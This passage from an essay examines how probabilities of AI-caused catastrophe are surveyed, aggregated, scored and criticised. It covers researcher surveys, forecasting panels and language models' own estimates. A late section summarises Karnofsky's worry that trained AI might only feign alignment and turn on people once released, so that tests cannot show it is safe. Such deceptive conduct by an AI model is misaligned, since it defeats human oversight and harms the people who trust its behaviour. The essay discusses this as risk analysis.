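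AI researchers use numbers all day, so seeing example odds would probably change their estimates much less. Those who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher figures. Still, nobody seems to have tested the effect of example odds on a few hundred researchers, which would be easy to do.

Other survey answers suggest that some researchers aren't firmly committed to these numbers. In the 2024 round, 83% thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, but only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey that let more than 4,000 AI researchers name any worry, in which just 3% named existential risk as their main one. Someone who really believed there was a 10% chance of catastrophe would probably bring it up, though these answers don't strictly contradict that estimate,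 since the catastrophe might be more than thirty years away.

### Whether worried researchers were more likely to reply

Critics have attacked the surveys since the 2023 results appeared, including in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A common objection is that 85% of the people invited that year didn't reply, so the results might come mostly from those who were already worried. In the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one participant doubted that so many people could all be experts. Another replied that the survey was aimed at people who publish in machine learning, and that the paper stressed how few of them had thought at length about AI's long-term effects.

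Grace responds to the self-selection criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, so people had a reason to take part whatever they thought about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but many of them had probably left before extinction first came up, on the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

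She accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to reply, but thinks there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and not all of those would be AI safety researchers. She also found that women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often but gave higher estimates of the risk, so including more of them would have raised the result.

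Grace concludes that a "massive bias" is unlikely, which seems right, but a smaller one could still lower the median. In 2023, about 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If fewer than 49% of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. It's easy to imagine a gap of nine percentage points between people who answer a survey about AI's future and people who ignore it. The median might only fall to 3% or 4%, though, which would still be worrying.

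Her best evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the result is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". These people are very unlikely to have replied because they were campaigning about AI risk. But their answers make the other problem worse, because people who have barely considered a question are the most likely to write "5%" as a polite way of saying "probably not".

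*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may also contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Changing how people are invited would not fix such a bias. It is hard to say whether it would raise or lower P(doom) estimates, because a person who believes in AI's potential may expect dangerous systems sooner but may also expect them to turn out well.

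### Groups that consist mostly of worried people

People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In a February 2026 survey, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk research, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. These figures cover only the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

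Selection can produce a gap like this even if people at the meeting reason the same way as people outside it. Imagine 2,000 researchers, of whom 1,900 put the risk at 5% and 100 put it at 40%. Their median is 5%. Half of the more worried group attend a conference on preventing extinction, because they have built their careers around the problem, but only one in a hundred of the others do. The conference then has 50 people who say 40% and 19 who say 5%, so its median is 40%.

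This isn't a reason to ignore the 59. They have probably spent more time on the question than almost any of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey, many of whom don't know the basic arguments if they resemble the people in Field's survey. But we can't tell how much of the 25% comes from what the 59 have learned, and how much comes from the departure of people who learned the same things and stopped worrying.

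The effect was even stronger at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean estimate was 50.5% before the event began. The organisers adapted AI Impacts' question, adding a note about AI development going "unimpeded" and asking people to choose a range instead of writing a number. Both changes, and the two years of AI progress since the 2023 survey, may have raised the result. But the simplest explanation is that people who attend an event on AI risk are already worried about it.

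Interviews have the same problem of unrepresentative samples. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, published conversations with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at at least 10% and called that absurdly high. As SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes, Palisade says that the twelve aren't representative. It found them through its own contacts, and those who agreed to talk were mostly people with something to say.

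The table collects comparable figures on extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The last row gives answers from AI systems instead of people, and comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

| Who answered | When | Number of answers | What was different about the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 | 149 | General version | 5% | 15.7% |
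| AI researchers (15% replied) | Autumn 2023 | 1,321 | General version | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers (same survey) | Autumn 2023 | 655 | Within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers (same survey) | Autumn 2023 | 661 | Caused by human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI researchers (10% replied) | December 2024 | Part of 1,489 | General version | 10% | 18.3% |
| People due to attend the summit | February 2026 | 59 | Before 2100, with no cause named | 25% | 34% |
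| Audience at Harvard | Published March 2026 | Not comparable | AI development "unimpeded"; ranges to choose from | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Language models | November 2026 | 241 | General version | 10% | 10.2% |

Several smaller polls from autumn 2026 aren't in the table because they have no published median or mean for this outcome. Between 1 and 9 October, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least 10%. That share is not far from the 51% in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, though "catastrophe" may cover much smaller disasters than the outcome in that survey.

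The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of human control by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. Most surveys don't capture that last view, because people who hold it either skip the question or write down a number anyway.

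Pollsters usually ask the public to describe the risk in words instead of numbers. The polling firm Public First questioned 2,100 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, a few days after Coxon's thread. Kommersant's *Politico* reports that 63% saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity: 17% thought it almost certain, 20% called the risk considerable and 26% called it moderate. A "moderate" risk could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another, so this result can't be converted into a P(doom).

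### The median and the mean of five people

The mean is higher than the median in every human survey in the table that has a single figure for the median, and in AI Impacts' surveys it is often about three times as high. A few high estimates can raise the mean well above the median. Suppose five researchers put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. The median is the middle estimate, 5%, but the mean is 16%, and more than three quarters of that comes from the 62% estimate.

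If she raises her estimate from 62% to 92%, the mean rises to 22% and the median stays at 5%. If the researcher in the middle moves from 5% to 10% instead, the median doubles and the mean rises by only one point, to 17%. Much the same thing happened between AI Impacts' 2023 and 2024 surveys.

As with Carlsmith's range, answers can be much further above a typical 5% than below it. The median describes a typical researcher, and a reporter who wants to say what "most researchers think" should use it. But the median stays almost the same whether the most worried fifth of researchers say 20% or 90%.

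The mean has a different use. Suppose a minister thinks that one of the five researchers understands AI correctly, but has no idea which. She gives each researcher 200 out of 1,000 possible futures. Doom happens in 2, 4, 10, 20 and 124 of them, or 160 altogether, so her own estimate should be 16%, the mean of the five answers. But she should use this method only if she thinks the person who says 62% is as likely to be right as the others. If that person's number came from a bad mood or a misreading of the question, it shouldn't get a fifth of the weight.

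Some forecasters prefer a compromise. They turn each probability into odds, multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back into a probability, which is 7% for these researchers. This method keeps one very high answer from dominating, but very low answers can have a large effect. If the first researcher changes her answer from 1% to 0%, the result is 0%, whatever the others say. Some people do answer 0% in real surveys, so anyone using this method has to decide how to handle those answers.

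### Panels of experts and superforecasters

Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys don't have to defend their answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which later ran the collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters, held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another about the risks to humanity. Neither group persuaded the other, and the experts' estimates of existential risk from AI remained roughly ten times as high as the superforecasters'.

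Averaging is a poor way to settle such a dispute, because the result depends on whom the organiser invites to the panel. Suppose that every expert says 5% and every superforecaster says 0.5%. If the panel has 50 of each, its mean is 2.75%, which nobody on it believes. The median is 5% if 60 of the 100 members are experts, but 0.5% if only 40 are. When a panel divides like this, it is better to report both groups' figures and consider which group is more likely to be right, based partly on their past accuracy.

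The Institute also runs a standing panel of experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public, and tracks how accurate their predictions are. In late spring 2026 it asked them about a disaster caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of an article by the news agency, treats the panel as the best available attempt to answer whether AI will kill us all. The article concludes that it probably won't, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

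The answers can't be compared directly with the figures in the table, because humanity could recover from a disaster of that size, about 800 million deaths, and an AI takeover that killed nobody wouldn't count as one.

The threshold for catastrophe can greatly affect estimates. The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which set a much lower bar, gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030 under business as usual. The same person could give a 20% chance that AI kills a million people, a 4% chance that it kills a tenth of humanity and a 1% chance that it kills everyone, and look very worried or hardly worried depending on which one a survey asked about.

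Asking about several sizes of disaster avoids this. The Institute does so in its Automatic AI Risks Outlook, where the forecasters are AI systems. It also makes some mistakes easy to spot. Any event that kills everyone also kills a tenth of humanity, so a forecaster who gives the larger disaster a higher probability has made a mistake. We may also learn within a few years whether the forecasts of the smaller disasters were any good, whereas no one would be alive to check a forecast of extinction that came true.

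### Errors that everybody shares

Asking more people makes an average more precise, but it doesn't correct errors they share. Suppose the woman selling her flat asks fifty friends how likely her buyer is to pull out. Some are gloomy and some are cheerful, and their guesses average 20%. Her neighbour knows that the buyer has already pulled out of two purchases, but none of the friends do. If she asks fifty more friends who don't know it either, she will still get about 20%.

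Answers to AI Impacts' general question of 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, a measure of how far a typical answer was from the mean. Dividing this by the square root of the number of respondents shows how far the mean might be off just because of who happened to answer. This error would be about 5 points with 20 respondents, and was about 0.6 with the actual 1,321. So the survey measured the average opinion of AI researchers very accurately, leaving aside any bias from people who didn't reply.

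It doesn't tell us how accurate that opinion is. If all AI researchers underestimate the risk by 10 points, because they like their work or because current systems seem harmless, the survey will be 10 points too low whether it has 20 respondents or 20,000. It will be too high if the same alarming articles have made them all overestimate the risk. Nobody can detect such an error from the spread of the answers. The fifty friends would have looked more reliable if they had all said 20%, even though they wouldn't have known any more about the buyer.

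### What language models answer

Answers from the 241 language models in the table vary far less than people's answers do. On 6 November 2026, Kauk sent AI Impacts' general question to models from 33 developers, five times at each reasoning level a model offers. The middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers in 2023.

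The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include AI Impacts' own surveys and many articles about them, so their answers shouldn't be counted as the opinions of 241 new experts. They referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the 10% is probably not an independent judgement and may be something like an average of what people have written, adjusted by the developers' later training.

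Kauk also gave the models four possible causes to choose from. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of their answers, and malicious use almost none. In the Cybernews poll, however, 38% of researchers named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. The two questions differ, since a terrorist with an AI system could do terrible harm without ending humanity. But people who write about extinction from AI also write mostly about losing control of it, and the models' answers may simply reflect that.

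Kauk's results do show what people are likely to hear from a chatbot. Someone who asks three different models will probably get an answer near 10% each time, and may take the second and third as confirmation of the first. Kauk warns that AI systems may give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. This could also affect later surveys. If researchers ask a model before they fill in their answers, their numbers will move towards 10%, and developers may then train new models on the survey results.

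Two findings are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) to 13.2% at $16. When models reasoned for longer, their best guess stayed about the same, but the top of their range rose, by 2.7 percentage points from the medium setting to the maximum. More capable models may better understand what systems like them could do. They may also remember more of the literature on AI risk, or companies with expensive models may train them to discuss it more seriously.

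The release dates don't help much in deciding between these explanations. Newer models gave estimates that were closer together than those of older models but no higher on average, even though the newer models could do a great deal more. Kauk suggests a better test, which is to train a model without published estimates and see whether it still answers 10%. A large change would be strong evidence that the models had been repeating our estimates.

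## Judging whether an estimate can be trusted

Chatbots and AI researchers both typically put the risk at about 10%, but their agreement proves little if none of them has a reliable way of arriving at the number. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, argue that nobody has one. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) attracted enough renewed interest for them to reissue it in autumn 2026. (Arvind Narayanan is not the Prakash Narayanan who puts the chance of doom at zero.)

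### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do has to explain why, especially if the restrictions mainly harm some of them. Limiting the open release of AI models, for example, would hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models. If the government's reason is a forecast, it needs to give evidence for it, just as somebody who announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years would be asked for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic.

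A forecaster could estimate a probability by counting similar cases. This works well for car accidents, where an insurer's estimate might change by only 20% or so depending on which drivers it counts. It is harder for political events, because a country leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Extinction by AI is even more unusual. Forecasters have compared it to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

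The four reference classes in an earlier section gave widely different starting figures, which supports this criticism. But giving even a little weight to the most alarming class raises the estimate a good deal, so doubt about which class to use doesn't favour a low number.

The forecaster could instead deduce the number from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, even though nobody has seen one cause a global catastrophe. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer larger ones are, and can use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. We have no such theory for AI. Some researchers use the human brain's computing power to estimate how much AGI would need, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people would lose control of it. Carlsmith divides his argument into six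 steps, but he assigns each step's probability by judgement.

The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. The forecasters still disagreed this much after arguing with one another for months. Narayanan and Kapoor read their written reasons and found mostly speculation that anybody might offer, for example that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill us by accident.

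### What a track record shows

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate might still ask people to trust it because her earlier forecasts were good. The usual test is calibration, which measures whether things she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.

Two estate agents each forecast the same hundred sales, and twenty of the sales fall through. The first agent gives every sale a 20% chance of falling through. The second gives eighty sales a 5% chance, and four of those fall through. She gives the other twenty an 80% chance, and sixteen of those fall through. Both agents are perfectly calibrated, but the second is much more useful, because she can tell which sales are likely to fall through.

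The Brier score measures this difference. It squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and the first agent averages 0.16 while the second averages 0.07. The logarithmic score penalises forecasters much more heavily for being confident and wrong. Anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

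A good forecasting record on one subject may mean little on another. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if someone with an excellent record on elections predicted an alien landing, few people would start to expect aliens. *Not Even Wrong* (2026), an essay from Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and philosophy, makes the same point about superforecasters. They became well calibrated on questions that resolved fairly soon and resembled earlier events, so they could learn from their mistakes, but none of this applies to the question of extinction by AI.

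It is also hard to tell from forecasters' scores whether they overestimate rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the exact probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. They forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster, but he would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for a better Brier score. G's habit affects only one forecast in a hundred and barely worsens her score each time, while luck has a large effect on both scores.

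Fewer forecasts than this are needed if F and G forecast the same events, because their scores are then identical for everything above 1%. About 100,000 are enough under either rule. Checking only G's lowest forecasts is quicker still. If she has given 1% to 300 unrelated events and none has happened, 1% was probably too high, because if the chance really were 1%, at least one would have happened about 95% of the time.

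A few hundred questions could be enough to identify a forecaster who habitually gives a 1% chance to one-in-a-million events. But showing that a forecaster's 0.01% estimates are too high would take about 30,000 questions. Neither test would show whether a habit found in forecasts of coups or volcanic eruptions also affects the person's forecasts about AI.

### Nobody can score a forecast of extinction that comes true

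People can score forecasts of extinction only if humanity survives, and in that case the lowest forecast always gets the best score. If we are still here in 2036, someone who gave a 0% chance of extinction by then gets a perfect Brier score of 0, someone who said 10% gets 0.01, and someone who said 50% gets 0.25. These scores would be the same whether we had been safe all along or very lucky.

Nobody could ever penalize a forecaster for wrongly giving extinction a 0% chance, which weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for suspecting that the estimates are too high. They argue that the infinite penalty for a wrong 0% encourages unsure forecasters to choose a number near the top of their range. Forecasters may still avoid very low numbers out of habit.

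Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster does best by reporting the mean of her range, not the top. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, she should report 0.37%. That is nearly four times her middle value, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is also the probability she should use for a bet.

The tournament's organisers had no outcome to score forecasts against, so they rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. This method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some other settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid policies. It relies on people becoming more accurate when they try harder. With little evidence to find, they might instead stay close to the last tournament's median forecasts, and the forecasts would converge without becoming more accurate.

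An essay from the Cosmos Institute calls P(doom) unfalsifiable because an estimate of, say, 30% is consistent with both catastrophe and survival. It concludes that no observation could settle a disagreement between someone who estimates 95% and someone who estimates 50%.

Survival can count heavily against a high estimate of doom if the estimate has a deadline. Suppose one person gives a 95% chance of doom by 2035, another gives 50%, and in 2036 everyone is fine. The second person had given this outcome a 50% chance and the first only 5%, so the second person considered it ten times as likely. That is a good reason to trust the second person more from then on. But nobody will ever be able to use extinction as evidence against a low estimate, and estimates with no deadline, such as Yampolskiy's 99.99%, can't be tested even by survival.

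### Uncertainty in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using P(doom) estimates to justify burdensome restrictions. They do not claim that the risk is zero or that forecasting is useless. They accept in principle that people can give probabilities to one-off events, and they don't object to P(doom) as an academic exercise or as an aid to companies' own decisions. The preface to the reissued essay adds that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI.

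Shapira replied within days of the original essay in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), whose notes dismiss the argument as a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. But someone can accept that theory entirely and still doubt that a particular belief is a good enough reason for a law.

A commenter on the essay raises a better objection. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. The commenter asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asks whether the policies shouldn't also be good ones if the risk is high. Helping hospitals resist cyberattacks, for instance, is sensible at any level of risk, but wouldn't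 be nearly enough if the risk were 20%.

The essay also considers only biases that would make estimates too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to calculate how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Both biases are plausible, but AI researchers also have careers and sometimes fortunes that depend on the technology, which could make their estimates too low.

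Narayanan and Kapoor leave out biases of that kind because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have to prove their case. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

Avoiding numbers is also hard, because decisions can imply them. Suppose a safety measure costs £10 million and would certainly prevent an accident that does £1 billion of damage. A minister who rejects it on cost is acting as if the accident has less than a 1% chance of happening, even if she refuses to estimate it. This is only an upper limit, so she needn't decide between 0.2% and 0.02%. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay itself implies a similar limit. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times what they would consider techno-optimist,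 which puts their own limit at around 0.015%.

Cosmos Institute suggests how institutions can act without a P(doom) estimate. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, decide in advance which observable harms will trigger a response, and change course as evidence arrives. This is good advice, though choosing the triggers still requires some idea of how likely and how bad the harms are.

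The essay adds that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without a headline probability of the next pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), makes this example less encouraging. Shortly before Covid, an international report estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1–2 per person per year. At least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them.

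They blame this on voters, who reward spending on relief more than spending on preparation. If that is right, a better P(doom) wouldn't by itself lead to better policy either. In the same follow-up, they consider the warnings of AI doom sincere rather than a publicity stunt, but wrong and harmful to AI safety. They agree that societies spend far too little on protection against catastrophes, and see AI as making existing dangers worse.

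### Evidence that could correct an estimate

Cosmos Institute judges a probability by whether real-world evidence could reveal an error in it. In 1662 a London merchant, John Graunt, used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. If he had doubled that figure by mistake, anybody with the same records could have shown the error. Similarly, if an epidemiologist had said in early 2020 that Covid killed 10% of the people it infected, when the real figure was closer to 1%, hospital data would soon have revealed the mistake.

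Epidemiologists could use the number of patients in hospital to predict deaths, and then check the prediction by counting the deaths. AI researchers can measure things such as how often a model deceives its testers, but they have no tested way to get from such a measurement to the chance of human extinction.

Small disasters are easier to count, and Harford thinks we might learn something about large ones from them. The AI forecasters of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. However, titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend we found would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, and the worry is about future ones.

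Even without a record of past cases to count, a reader can check whether the reasoning behind an estimate is consistent. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an article in Breakthrough Journal, does this with a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads, but thought an AI might secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to make the planet uninhabitable. The article's writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads. Their question shows that the study assumed different abilities in different scenarios, but not whether the risk is higher or lower than RAND thought.

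We can score forecasts of AI progress much sooner than forecasts of doom, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on AI progress deserves some trust. But the questions have to be precise. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought exam results were a poor guide to what AI would do in the real world.

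People who predict AI's future have often expected too little of it. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of doubting, with each new generation of language models since 2019, that AI would get much more intelligent. One person's mistakes are weak evidence about other forecasters, but panels have also underestimated AI. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress.

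A forecaster who underestimated AI progress should revise her P(doom), but perhaps not by much. Suppose she gave a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2050 and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it was built, for a total of 2%. If she now thinks superintelligence by 2050 is 80% likely, her total rises to 4%. Her error about progress doesn't show that the 5% was wrong, though she might raise it because faster progress would leave less time to make AI safe. Likewise, a forecaster who was right about progress may still be wrong about whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

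### Estimates close to zero or to certainty

An estimate of 99.9% is equivalent to odds of 999 to 1. Someone starting at 50% would need three independent pieces of evidence to get there, each ten times as likely in a world headed for doom as in a safe one. Getting from 50% down to 0.01% would take four pieces of equal strength favoring safety.

An argument that seems to prove such an extreme number may also contain a mistake. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that doom is practically impossible, but would put the risk at 10% if the argument were wrong. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that it is wrong, her estimate can't be lower than 0.1%. To reach 0.01%, she would have to be 99.9% sure of the argument. If she instead had an argument that doom is certain, and would otherwise put the risk at 50%, she would have to be 99.8% sure of it to reach 99.9%. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom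 as saying that this possibility of error "often dominates" when a risk is unlikely but its consequences would be enormous.

Some fields have strong enough evidence to support a very low figure, as with asteroid impacts. For AI, such evidence might be a proof that nobody can build a dangerous system within the period the estimate covers, or a long record of AI systems that could have taken over and didn't.

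An estimate depends heavily on the period it covers. Hubinger's 10% over ten years, spread evenly, is only 0.02% for any particular week, so even a very worried person could give a tiny probability for next week. Giving a tiny probability for the whole future is a much bolder claim. LeCun, whose figure was below 0.01%, also said in Axios that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. That comparison is easier to defend than his figure, because someone who puts the chance of a nuclear holocaust at 5% could agree with it and have a P(doom) of 1%.

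No evidence can ever change an estimate of exactly zero, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. Prakash Narayanan told Shapira that he expects much crazier events than the attack on Hugging Face, and that all biological creatures might even die, but he completely rules out doom by 2050. He argues that AI is a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single AI can take over. That may be a good reason for a low number, but to get to zero he would have to be certain that the competition will hold and that AI systems competing with one another won't kill us.

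At the other extreme, an estimate of 99.9% means that every route to survival is almost certain to fail. If the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues were independent and equally promising, each could have only about one chance in 4,000 of succeeding. For Yampolskiy's 99.99%, the chance would be about one in 40,000. Justifying such estimates would take something like a proof that nobody can control superintelligence, along with overwhelming evidence that people will build it anyway and that it won't spare us.

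An estimate of 99.99% is somewhat less extreme if it has no deadline, because a 1% risk every year adds up to more than 99.99% over a thousand years. But that assumes the risk never falls, which would mean humanity went a thousand years without finding a lasting solution.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, thinks many people on both sides are too confident. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Open Philanthropy funds, he discussed what happens if developers keep training AI the usual way, by rewarding behaviour that looks good to people. The AI might learn to do what people want, or it might learn to look as if it does while pursuing something else. Karnofsky thinks nobody knows which. He said the usual approach "could totally go fine, and it could totally go disastrously", and that surprisingly few people believe both.

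Testing may not establish whether an AI is safe, because the AI might only be pretending, as Carlsmith and Grace also warned. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him. They turn on him once they have it, and an AI could likewise turn on people after its release without any change in its goals.

Anyone who accepts this reasoning will find it hard to put the chance of disaster below about 10% or above about 90%, assuming developers build very powerful AI and train it in the usual way. Someone who doubts that they will do so by 2035 can put the overall chance of disaster by that date below 10% without being overconfident.

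Not knowing is also not enough by itself to justify a wide range, since nobody knows for certain that aliens won't land next year either. Karnofsky's case depends on there being believable stories in which training works and believable stories in which it fails. To go below 10% with good reason, a forecaster would have to show why the bad stories are much less likely than they seem, for example with a test that an AI couldn't pass by pretending. (Karnofsky mentioned in the interview that he is married to the president of Anthropic.)

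### What a forecast is for

How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on its purpose. Harford points out that people often make predictions for reasons other than helping anyone decide, such as making conversation, attracting attention or building a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, became famous partly by advertising the forecasts that had come true. Harford also describes how King Louis XI of France, who planned to have his astrologer killed, asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, which gave Louis a reason to keep him alive.

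Even an accurate forecast may not help people decide what to do. Harford describes a company that made mainframes, the room-sized computers that large organisations used. Its planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider what kind of machine would provide it. They could have been exactly right about demand and still have failed to prepare for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government could know that the risk from AI was exactly 10% and still not know whether to protect laboratories against theft, test models before release or stop training them. Harford wonders whether exchanging P(doom)s is a way to start a conversation about what to do or a way to avoid it.

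### Questions to ask about a number

A reader who comes across a P(doom) can ask:

- **What does it cover?** Find out the event, the deadline and the conditions. Without a deadline, even a hundred safe years wouldn't count against the estimate.
- **Where did it come from?** It might come from past cases, a series of steps, intuition or other people's estimates. If there are steps, replace the one you trust least with your own figure and see how much the total changes.
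- **What has the forecaster been right about?** Forecasts of AI progress are more relevant than forecasts of elections. For a very low estimate, look at what happened to other things the forecaster called very unlikely.
- **What would change it?** Ask for something we could observe within a year or two, and how far the number would move. An answer of "nothing" is a bad sign at either end of the scale.
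- **How sure is the forecaster of the main argument?** This matters most for estimates below 0.1% or above 99%. Ask what the risk would be if the argument were wrong, and check that the estimate leaves enough room for that.
- **Who might want it to be higher or lower?** Consider donations and status among worried people as well as salaries and shares in AI companies. A motive is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't refute it.
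- **Would a different number change the decision?** If you would do the same at 1% and at 30%, you don't need to know which is right. If you would act at 5% but not at 2%, you need better evidence than anyone now has.

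## Estimating the chance of good and middling outcomes

Suppose Lena and Omar both estimate a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, but have very different views about the other 90%.

| Outcome in 2100 | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 10% | 10% |
| Middling outcome | 10% | 80% |
| Good outcome, much better than the present | 80% | 10% |

Subtracting a P(doom) from 100% gives the chance that AI causes no existential catastrophe, which covers everything from a slightly worse version of today's world to the best possible future. Reading Omar's 10% as a 90% chance of things going well would wrongly make him seem even more hopeful than Lena.

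Their disagreement is easier to test than one about extinction, because people would survive a middling outcome and could check the forecasts against it. If the world of 2100 is middling, Omar will have given that result eight times the probability Lena did.

People can misread survey results in the same way. Müller and Bostrom (2016) found in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that experts put the chance of machine intelligence turning out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. That figure isn't a P(doom), because it can include outcomes that are bad but not catastrophic. Subtracting it from one doesn't give the chance of a good outcome either, since the remaining two thirds includes futures in which AI makes little difference for better or worse.

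### Dividing up the remaining probability

Marta, the imaginary forecaster from an earlier section, gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2100, and a 35% chance of an existential catastrophe if they do. Her unconditional chance of catastrophe is 31.5%. She gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence, and a 58.5% chance that somebody builds it and humanity avoids catastrophe. She still has to estimate how well things go in the futures that make up that 58.5%. Suppose she expects modest gains in a fifth of them, large but unequal gains in two fifths, and broad flourishing in two fifths.

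| Outcome | The world in 2100 | Marta's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | Humans are extinct or have permanently lost most of their potential | 31.5% |
| AI progress stalls | Nobody has built superintelligence | 10% |
| Modest gains | Superintelligence exists, but typical incomes in rich countries are less than ten times today's | 11.7% |
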